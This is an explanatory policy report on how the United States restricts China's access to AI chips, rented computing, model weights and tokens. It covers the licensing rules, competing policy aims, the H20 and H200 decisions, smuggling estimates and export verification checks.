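# Restricting Chips, Model Weights and Tokens: The Choices in US AI Policy Toward China

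## The four routes by which American AI reaches China

The United States limits China's access to advanced AI mainly through export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the most important of these rules for AI, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS began restricting the most powerful AI chips in October 2022. *Beyond Chips*, a July 2026 overview from the think tank American Action Forum, describes how the restrictions later spread to computing power that customers use over a network and then to finished models.

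The official worry is largely military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from November, officials argued that large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where most people would write AI, because a presidential order requires it.)

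Suppose a parcel company in Shenzhen wants a chatbot to tell customers where their deliveries are. Someone first has to train a model. Training software has the model repeatedly guess the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and after each guess it adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make later guesses slightly better. When training ends, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can use the model.

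Running the model is a separate job from training it. A customer types "Where is my parcel?", the chips combine the question with the weights, and a reply comes out one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. "Parcel" might be a single token and "undeliverable" three or four. Providers charge for the use of their models by the token. A model that stays on its provider's servers is called a hosted model. The parcel company reaches it through an API, an interface that lets the company's software send questions and receive tokens. Both jobs use computing power, but training at large scale takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, according to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*, a 2026 analysis of US policy.

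US policymakers aren't worried about AI that handles parcel deliveries, but a general-purpose model that can do this may also be good at finding security holes in other people's software. A buyer who gets one ability usually gets the other.

### Four ways to get the chatbot

The company can buy chips, install them in Shenzhen, and use them to train its own model or run someone else's. It then needs nothing further from any American firm. No other route gives it anything as versatile, since the same chips can train next year's model too. BIS can stop the sale by refusing a licence, and the chip's designer or any distributor along the way can stop it by refusing to sell. There are few designers to watch. American Action Forum puts US firms' share of the world's AI computing capacity at 96 per cent in late 2025, with Nvidia alone at 67 per cent. Distributors are harder to watch, and smugglers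 still get chips through because enforcers cannot track them at scale.

A Chinese company can also rent chips in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia. It sends its data and programs there over the network and keeps the results, which may be the complete weights of a new model, but it loses the use of the chips when the contract ends. BIS can refuse the original shipment of chips to Malaysia or attach conditions to it, and the data centre's operator can turn the customer down or cut it off partway through. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. The article attributes the rise to data centres that sold computing power to Chinese customers, but allows that some of the chips probably went on to China.

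The company could avoid the entire cost of training by obtaining another developer's model weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model from a public site, but the developer of a closed-weight model keeps the file private, so the company would need the developer's consent or a stolen copy. Once it has the weights, the company can copy, alter and run the model indefinitely, provided it has the chips to do so. The developer could have prevented this by not publishing the file or by guarding it better, and BIS could in principle require a licence for a private transfer. *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* points out that once the file is published, nobody can reliably recall the copies.

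Tokens are the most limited purchase. The parcel company opens an account, sends questions and keeps the answers, but it never holds a chip or a weight. The provider handles every request and can close the account at any moment, but it may not know who is asking. In June 2026, a US directive restricted foreign nationals' access to the two most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). A customer still has the stored answers after an account is closed, and with enough of them can train another model, a technique engineers call distillation.

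Nearly all the checking for chip sales and model weights has to happen before the transfer, because a supplier cannot take back shipped chips or downloaded weights. A supplier that misjudges a customer renting chips or buying tokens can still cut off access.

### What counts as an export, and when it needs a licence

Under the legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), any shipment or transmission out of the United States counts as an export, whatever the method. The bureau's beginner's guide, *Introduction To Commerce Department Export Controls* (2010), gives as examples uploading software, faxing a schematic and conveying technology in a telephone call. Gifts and deliveries to a company's own foreign subsidiary also count.

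The definition is narrower about what is exported. It covers only items, which are commodities, software and "technology", a term these rules use for technical know-how such as blueprints and design plans. Services are not items, and BIS regulates them only in special cases, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

Under *Part 734* of its regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over US-origin items wherever they are, and over certain foreign-made goods produced with US technology or in a plant built on it. A Malaysian firm that resells American chips to a buyer in China can therefore need a US licence.

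Most exports need no licence. To find out whether one is needed, an exporter must establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. The exporter first looks the item up in the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed type of item a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. Servers that contain them fall under 4A090, where 4 stands for computers. Items that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has authority over but does not list are classed as EAR99. BIS's *What is an ECCN?* explains that these usually travel without a licence unless the destination, the recipient or the use is a problem. The exporter then checks the item's code against the destination. In the 2010 guide's example, a lie detector needed a licence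 for Honduras but not for Iceland.

When an exporter applies for a license, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application, often with the State, Energy and Defense departments. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China of chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

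These rules apply to China because it belongs to Country Group D:5, the set of countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* takes the list from the State Department. National Law Review counts 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is outside the group, so the AI rules name it separately.

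The restrictions on AI chips depend on where the recipient company is headquartered as well as where the chips are sent. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences when the chips are for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China. An exporter therefore still needs a licence to supply a Shenzhen firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

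Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, known as a deemed export. If an American chip design company shows controlled design know-how to a Chinese engineer in its California office, the law treats that as an export to China, the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form that machines run. It also exempts US permanent residents and certain protected persons, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

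The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule, by sending it an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for named items, users or uses. For foreign-made items, the bureau's regulations on scope allow designated officials to give this notice orally and follow up in writing within two working days. These letters are quick and can be precisely targeted, but competitors and customers may never see the terms.

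### The 2009 opinion on cloud computing

Rented computing and tokens fit badly into a system built around items, because the customer never receives the chip or the weights. On 13 January 2009, when the industry looked very different, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) issued an advisory opinion, a written reply to a question about how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing. Providers had begun to let customers store data or run programs on remote machines over the internet. BIS answered that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, since the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user.

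The provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, because the customer got the main benefit of sending it abroad. An existing licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines, in person or over a network. BIS exempted cloud services from this ban where a job runs across many machines and nobody can say which ones, because it decided that the ban could not work there.

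Even under the opinion, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or non-public manuals would be exporting them. An American provider still needed a licence if it knew its service would directly assist certain missile programmes or chemical or biological weapons. Treasury sanctions applied separately.

None of that affects the parcel company. It sends data to the chips in Malaysia and gets back results, but the chips stay there. When it uses a hosted model, it sends a question and gets back text, and the weights stay on the provider's server. Under the 2009 reasoning, neither provider has exported anything to the company.

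The argument needs one more step for tokens, because the customer uses the provider's software as well as its processors. An inquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) about a very similar case, online stores where customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. Morgan Lewis' *Exporting the Cloud* (2014), a law firm's note from the following month, reported that a new BIS opinion had reaffirmed that purely cloud-based services are generally outside the rules.

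The reasoning may not fit today's trade well. The inquirer in 2008 told BIS that the provider could not see what its customers ran, and BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. A company that rents thousands of chips for months to train one model differs greatly from the customers in that letter, and the host of a model processes every question it receives. Still, companies relied on the opinion for well over a decade. The remote access rule of November 2026 departs from it for large amounts of rented AI computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this a significant exception to widely cited guidance and questions whether BIS has the statutory power to impose the whole rule. The rule may affect some models that run in foreign data centres, but BIS has made no general rule for the sale of tokens.

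Model weights fall outside the controls for different reasons. Sending a file to China is plainly a transmission, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave the weights of the most advanced closed models their own control code, 4E091. BIS never enforced that rule and deleted the code in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Open weights benefit from a much older principle that the EAR do not cover software or technology its owner has made public without limits on passing it on. Whether a given release qualifies can depend on its terms.

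In early December 2026 the position in US law was this:

| Route | Thing controlled | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Physical: AI chips and the servers that contain them | EAR § 742.6, which requires a licence for items under 3A090 and 4A090 |
| Renting chips abroad | Physical: the same hardware, according to who uses its computing power | EAR § 744.24, which the remote access rule added in November 2026 |
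| Obtaining weights | Digital: a file | No dedicated control; general EAR rules for closed weights, while published weights are outside the EAR under § 734.7 |
| Buying tokens | Digital: access to a model on its provider's servers | No general control; orders to single companies, such as the June 2026 directive |

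## Deciding what a restriction is meant to achieve

American officials and analysts have given at least five different aims for limiting China's access to AI, and a restriction that serves one can defeat another. The announcement of the remote access rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) committed the United States to two of these aims, promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology and preventing uses that threaten national security.

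### The stated aims

The original aim of the chip controls was to slow the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, traces the October 2022 controls to a conclusion in the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). Many experts at the time expected models to keep improving as developers added data and computing power, so a country short of chips would fall behind. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a note by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to hold back China's chip industry as well as delay its advanced AI.

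In late 2026 this aim has powerful supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, wanted tighter limits than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Anthropic has a further reason to support it, according to Rhodium Group's December research note *Recursive Self-Denial*: American developers can slow down for safety's sake only if China does too.

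Some analysts want to limit how much AI China can run, regardless of who trained it. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* compares a country's chips to a workforce, since each one can run software that does a person's job. On this view, even a chip that is useless for training matters because it adds to the amount of AI China can run.

Others fear particular abilities. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reported that after the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. At a hearing on 3 December, Senator Elizabeth Warren told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States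 (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Denying only these abilities would not affect the parcel company's chatbot, but a chip seller can't be that selective, because the chip runs whatever its owner chooses.

A rival camp wants Chinese firms to keep buying American chips. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, argued that if China isn't buying American chips it is "innovating and making their own chips", Semafor reported. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in January that controlled sales of Nvidia's H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has an obvious commercial interest in selling to China. But he also argues, according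 to *Jensen Huang is a patriot, and he has a genuine strategy* in the sympathetic newsletter Dossier, that every order Nvidia wins there takes revenue from a Chinese chipmaker that would have spent it on catching up.

Finally, the United States can use the controls to bargain. ECIPE, a European trade think tank, read the July 2025 decision to allow sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, as part of an exchange in which Beijing eased its limits on rare earth exports. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025) suggested approving chips in batches, each only after Beijing gave something in return. The administration had already done something similar in the Gulf. It promised vast numbers of chips in May 2025, then took six months to approve 35,000, reportedly because Lutnick was waiting for Emirati investment.

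Officials told the Los Angeles Times in November 2026 that export controls were not up for negotiation with China. President Trump sounded less settled. He described two views, that the United States should not "insult" China and that it should do what it has to do, and declined to call either wrong. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reported that Lutnick had resisted new limits because he thought they would start a trade war.

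### Where the aims conflict

The United States can keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips only by selling them chips, which conflicts with the goal of denying them computing power. Supporters of either goal can cite the same evidence. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that Chinese developers trained 100 of 103 models on American hardware in 2024. Someone who wants dependence sees this as a sign that Chinese developers have few alternatives to American chips, while someone who wants denial sees it as a sign that those chips are helping China compete.

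It isn't clear that the dependence would last, although Nvidia's programming software, CUDA, is hard to leave because engineers have built on it for nearly two decades. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares a chip to a generator, whose maker has no control over the power it produces once it is running. The article also points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both moved much of their work off Nvidia's chips without a government telling them to. China's government is telling its firms to make that move, and Bessent said in November that they had ordered few H200s.

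Bargaining is hard to combine with either policy. A threat to cut off supply works only on a customer who needs the product, but every threat gives that customer a reason to look for another supplier. Just Security argues that the controls have already damaged American firms' reputation for reliability in China.

Rhodium Group has estimated the ratio between computing power installed in the United States and computing power available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In the first, a deal-making policy lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies. In the second, strict enforcement means no H200 licences and much less smuggling and renting.

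| Policy | US lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-making | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Advocates of selling say that strict controls push China to build its own chips faster. If they are completely right, strict enforcement brings fast growth in Chinese production, deal-making brings slow growth, and the lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. If the controls make no difference to Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the larger lead in both columns. So on these estimates, advocates of selling need an argument other than relative computing power in 2030, such as Nvidia's revenue, the risk of Chinese retaliation or what happens in the following decade.

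The value of a few years' lead depends on what AI can do by then. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that if superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) is within reach, the United States should tighten controls at every layer of the chip supply chain. In February, Brookings agreed that this would follow but reached the opposite conclusion, because it thought progress had hit a wall. That premise has since become harder to defend. By December, Rhodium Group thought that models able to build their own successors without human help might be getting close.

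### Anton Leicht's argument about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The chip is poor for training frontier models but very good for running them. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025 and reversed the decision that summer, which dismayed most people who had worked on the controls.

Anton Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* presents the best argument he could find for selling the H20 chip to China, without endorsing the conclusion. It starts from Washington's message to Beijing, as Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it in 2024, that the United States cared only about the most sensitive technology and was not trying to hold China back. Chinese planners responded by no longer counting on American training chips and setting out to spread AI through the whole economy, which takes few chips for training models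 but many for running them.

Leicht argued that a ban on the H20 would break that understanding. A stock of H20s won't produce a competitive frontier model, so Beijing would conclude that Washington was now targeting China's use of AI, and therefore its economy, since China wants AI in every business. Chinese officials would also wonder what Washington would restrict next. Leicht said the same reasoning could extend to API access and electrical infrastructure. China might then respond by sabotaging American projects, restricting more raw materials or moving sooner against Taiwan, which Washington has good reason not to provoke if it believes it is winning.

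Supporters of an H20 ban had answered Leicht's main point before he wrote. In *Ban the H20*, Venkat Somala argued that running models had become part of developing them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better with more computing power at that stage, and developers train later models on their output. AI agents can also run research experiments. The H20 suits this work because the speed of producing tokens often depends more on moving data out of memory than on raw calculation. It has more memory than the H100, a far stronger training chip, and Somala puts its peak speed in tokens per second 20 per cent higher. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), a group of policymakers and security professionals likewise called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities".

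Somala seems right about the technology. Leicht concedes that the line between running and training models is blurry, and it has become blurrier since, as developers use models for more of their own research. But Somala also wanted to slow the spread of AI through China's economy, which is the change Leicht expected Beijing to notice. The earlier policy may never have been as narrow as Blinken said. The December 2024 rules already targeted China's chip industry, and Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that controls meant for a few critical technologies had spread to large parts of the semiconductor and computing business.

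Leicht acknowledges that his guess about Chinese retaliation is the least certain part of his argument. He also raises the objection that each H20 China buys frees a Huawei chip for sale abroad, where it can compete with the American products the administration wants the world to use.

The argument applies even more directly to tokens. Most customers of a hosted model resemble the parcel company, so a ban on all Chinese API access would mainly limit ordinary business use of AI, though it would also hinder distillation. A ban covering only models with dangerous abilities would be much easier to present as a security measure.

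### Five tests for any restriction

Whatever the aim, anyone weighing a restriction can put the same five questions to it.

1. **What does it deny?** The answer should include an amount. Phillips-Robins argues that the number of chips China gets matters far more than which chips they are. If licensed sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands, many would replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. A restriction denies only what the buyer wouldn't have obtained some other way.

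2. **Whom must the seller identify?** Sometimes the immediate customer is enough, but often the seller has to look further. Under the remote access rule, BIS expects a chip exporter to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its own customers, including whether a Chinese company owns them indirectly (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Each extra layer gives a buyer another place to hide.

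3. **Can it be reversed?** This covers both a supplier's ability to withdraw access it has already given and a government's ability to lift a restriction and win the customers back. A Chinese firm that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not return when Washington changes its mind.

4. **What does it cost the seller and US allies?** Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion hit from the H20 restriction, and ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) argues that chip firms need worldwide sales to pay for their next products. Allies pay too. Washington has pressed Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan to give up Chinese business, and Phillips-Robins warns that they may ask why they should bother if American firms are selling.

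5. **Can the buyer get the same thing elsewhere?** BIS already uses a version of this test. For some chipmaking and supercomputer items, it reviews licence applications case by case if an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job (Bureau of Industry and Security). The answer can depend on the use. Somala reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C reached 60 per cent of the H100's performance in running models, while AI Frontiers says that training on Chinese chips is significantly slower and more expensive. A chip ban therefore does more to slow training than to stop China running models.

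### How much a seller can take back

A rough calculation shows how far chips and tokens differ on reversibility. The figures are illustrative. Suppose a chip produces 1,000 tokens a second when it is working, and works half the time. Over four years, or 1,461 days of 86,400 seconds, it produces:

1,000 × 0.5 × 86,400 × 1,461 ≈ 63 billion tokens

The speed is an assumption, and real speeds vary a great deal with the model, the length of the text and the number of customers the chip serves at once. The total is proportional to the speed, so a chip 20 per cent faster, which is Somala's figure for the H20's advantage over the H100, would produce about 76 billion tokens.

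If Washington changes its policy after a year, a company in Shenzhen that bought the chip will have produced about 16 billion tokens, and it will produce the other 47 billion whatever BIS decides. A company that bought tokens at the same rate from an American provider will also have its 16 billion, but it will get no more from that provider once its account closes, which could happen the next day.

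BIS can revoke a chip licence just as quickly, but that only stops chips that haven't shipped. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that Somala cites, estimated that Nvidia made more than a million H20s in 2024, the year before the restriction, and that most of them probably went to China. At the assumed rate, a million chips would produce about 63 quadrillion tokens in four years.

Leicht argues that a country that expects its economy to run on AI won't want to depend on chips rented in foreign data centres that someone else can switch off at a moment's notice. The same is true of tokens. The seller's ability to cut off access makes tokens safer to sell, but it also gives Chinese customers a reason to look for a supplier at home.

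## Restricting chips

BIS decides which chips need a licence for China mainly by how fast they calculate. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

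The regulations give the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Each of these steps counts as two operations, so the answer is the same. Most AI chips can work at several bit lengths, and BIS takes the highest result. For the H100, the choice of bit length hardly matters, because the chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Manufacturers also advertise a speed about twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS ignores it.

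### How the thresholds moved

Under the first threshold, set in October 2022, a chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The threshold included the data rate because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia reduced the data rate to 400 gigabytes a second, left the calculating speed unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

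In October 2023 BIS dropped the data exchange test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to restrict a chip. It also added a lower tier for weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, because a buyer could otherwise make up the difference with more small chips. The lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for especially dense chips. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368 and is not quite dense enough for the 1,600 threshold to apply.

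TPP does not account for memory, so a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's score could outperform it at producing tokens. When the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, it told Nvidia directly that the chip needed a licence and did not change the published thresholds.

The rule of 15 January 2026 left them alone too. An H200 still needs a licence for China, but the application now gets case-by-case review if the chip stays under two limits. The rule's text in the Federal Register (2026) sets them at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip moves data in and out of memory, of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. On the manufacturers' published speeds, the main chips compare as follows:

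| Chip | Trillion operations a second at 16 bits | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS seems to have set the limits to fit existing products, since the MI325X is less than one per cent below the first limit.

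To get case-by-case review, an exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

- the sale won't delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity from equal or better chips for American users;
- the total TPP of that chip sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what American customers have received since it went on sale;
- no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or use them over a network;
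- the buyer checks its own customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of expected remote users from China and certain other places;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before it leaves.

The limit of one half allows more than it may seem to, because it counts past American purchases. If American customers had bought two million H200s over the years, Nvidia could send a million to China, even after the Americans had moved on to newer chips. The rule also does not limit how many chips one buyer may link together.

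Oddly, US officials consider exports of the H200 chip to a Chinese company's data centre in Shenzhen case by case, but presume denial if the same company wants the chip for its subsidiary in Singapore.

### What Washington licensed and Beijing let in

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or about 750,000 in total. None of the firms had received any, according to Business Standard's *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*. A later Tom's Hardware article, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, put the limit at 100,000 chips per firm.

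The Chinese government was the main obstacle to purchases. Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that Chinese leaders were holding them up because "they're trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* reports that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves each purchase individually, and that state-funded data centres may not use foreign AI chips. In 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media then called that chip unsafe and outdated.

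In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. Beijing wanted most of the remaining chips kept off the mainland, and by November about 600,000 were sitting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Hong Kong's data centres can't run them all, because they have a total of about 581 megawatts. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 600,000 chips would need some 750 megawatts before cooling.

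Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the three months to 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* says this figure should not be read as H200 revenue alone. It adds that the United States charges a 25 per cent tariff on eligible H200s passing through on their way to China. Even if all the revenue came from the H200s in Hong Kong, it would be only $4,000 a chip, so customers had probably not yet paid for most of them. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

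Chinese companies still want American chips. CNA reports that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market in late October, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell to Chinese buyers, mainly for running models. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* quotes one source as saying that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of what customers requested.

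The January rule has added little to China's computing power, so returning to the old policy would remove little. That would change if Beijing decided to let the chips in, because several hundred thousand H200s are a short drive from Shenzhen and could arrive quickly.

### From the licence to the final location

Now suppose the parcel company wants Blackwell chips, which no licence would allow it to have. It pays a broker, who sets up a firm in Malaysia and orders servers for what looks like an ordinary data centre.

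The first chance to stop the deal comes when the seller decides whether it needs a licence and, if so, applies for one. BIS now requires licences for five countries where it thinks diversion is likely, including Malaysia. Under BIS guidance, exporters must ask questions when they see a warning sign, such as an order that doesn't suit the buyer's business. They also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what the chips are for.

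When the exporter ships the chips, it files the details electronically with the government. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how BIS or an auditor could compare the filing with the licence, the invoice, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receipts. This would catch a careless smuggler, but a competent one can forge documents. Even genuine documents may show only that the servers reached Malaysia.

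Resale is harder to follow. Customers buy chips from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or from resellers, which get their stock from a few large distributors. There are many resellers, and they are small and spread around the world. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know that it intends to divert the chips. The reseller is liable even if it is foreign. BIS can fine it from Washington, but the Justice Department must indict people and have them extradited to put them in prison.

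The last check is to inspect the data centre in person. In 2026, prosecutors alleged that three men connected with Super Micro had prepared to deceive inspectors. According to the indictment, the group had already shipped the real servers to China, so it filled the site with non-working replicas bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly met the inspectors while posing as an assistant from a local law firm. A Super Micro contractor later pleaded guilty in a $2.5 billion diversion case, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*.

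BIS does all this with a small budget and old technology. The administration has asked Congress to give the bureau $450 million in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

### How many chips get through

Nobody has a count of the chips smuggled into China, so estimates vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, worked from incomplete public evidence and estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and sources in the trade to document at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months of 2025, counting only what its reporters could trace.

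If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, as CNA's figures imply for late 2025, the network in the $2.5 billion case could have handled about 8,300 servers, or 67,000 chips. The real number depends on which chips they were and how many reached China. But if one case could involve tens of thousands of chips, the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range looks too low for a typical year.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained these models on Blackwell chips, as US officials had already said of DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. They can't show how many chips a developer used or where the chips were, and a company that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would presumably leave the same patterns as one that smuggled them.

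Prices suggest that smugglers can't meet the demand. Sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a Blackwell server in October.

### Subsidiaries and foundries

A Chinese company could also get chips without smuggling them, by buying through a subsidiary abroad. The October 2022 controls depended largely on where the chips were going, so a Shenzhen company barred from buying a chip could buy it through a subsidiary in Singapore. A year later BIS also began to consider where the buyer and its ultimate parent were headquartered, a test that the May 2026 guidance reaffirmed. The test works only if the seller can find out who the ultimate parent is. It also doesn't cover an independent Malaysian company that buys chips and rents them to Chinese customers.

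The other gap was at the foundries, the companies that manufacture chips for most chip designers. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan. A foundry can't always tell who will end up with the chips it makes. In 2024 investigators found silicon made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although Huawei had been under US restrictions for years. Another Chinese designer had apparently placed the order. Officials later told the think tank CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million pieces of this silicon. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two, so that would be enough for about a million processors if every piece worked.

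BIS responded in January 2025 by telling foundries to presume that an advanced chip above a certain size is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer ordered it or a trusted packaging company vouches for it. Foundries must also send BIS quarterly reports on some of their customers. This closes the gap for TSMC, but Chinese foundries can still make Huawei's chips. The United States tries to limit those foundries through separate controls on the machines they use.

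### Checking location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS, exporters or independent auditors could put in place within about a year. Some would establish where the chips are, others who is buying or using them, and others what the chips are doing. The authors rated each one by how reliably it would catch cheats ranging from small brokers to well-funded groups linked to a state. The ratings are their own judgement and don't come from trials. These are six of the ten:

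| Check | What it establishes | Rating | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Location: the right serial numbers are in the building | High | Replicas and false labels |
| Random return request | Location: the owner can produce a particular chip quickly | High | Moving a serial number to another chip |
| Response delay | Location: the chip is near a known server | High | Tampering with the network or the server |
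| Enhanced customer checks | User: who owns and runs the buyer | Medium | Complicated ownership |
| Comparison with the buyer's line of business | Use: the stated purpose is plausible | Low | A front company in a suitable trade |
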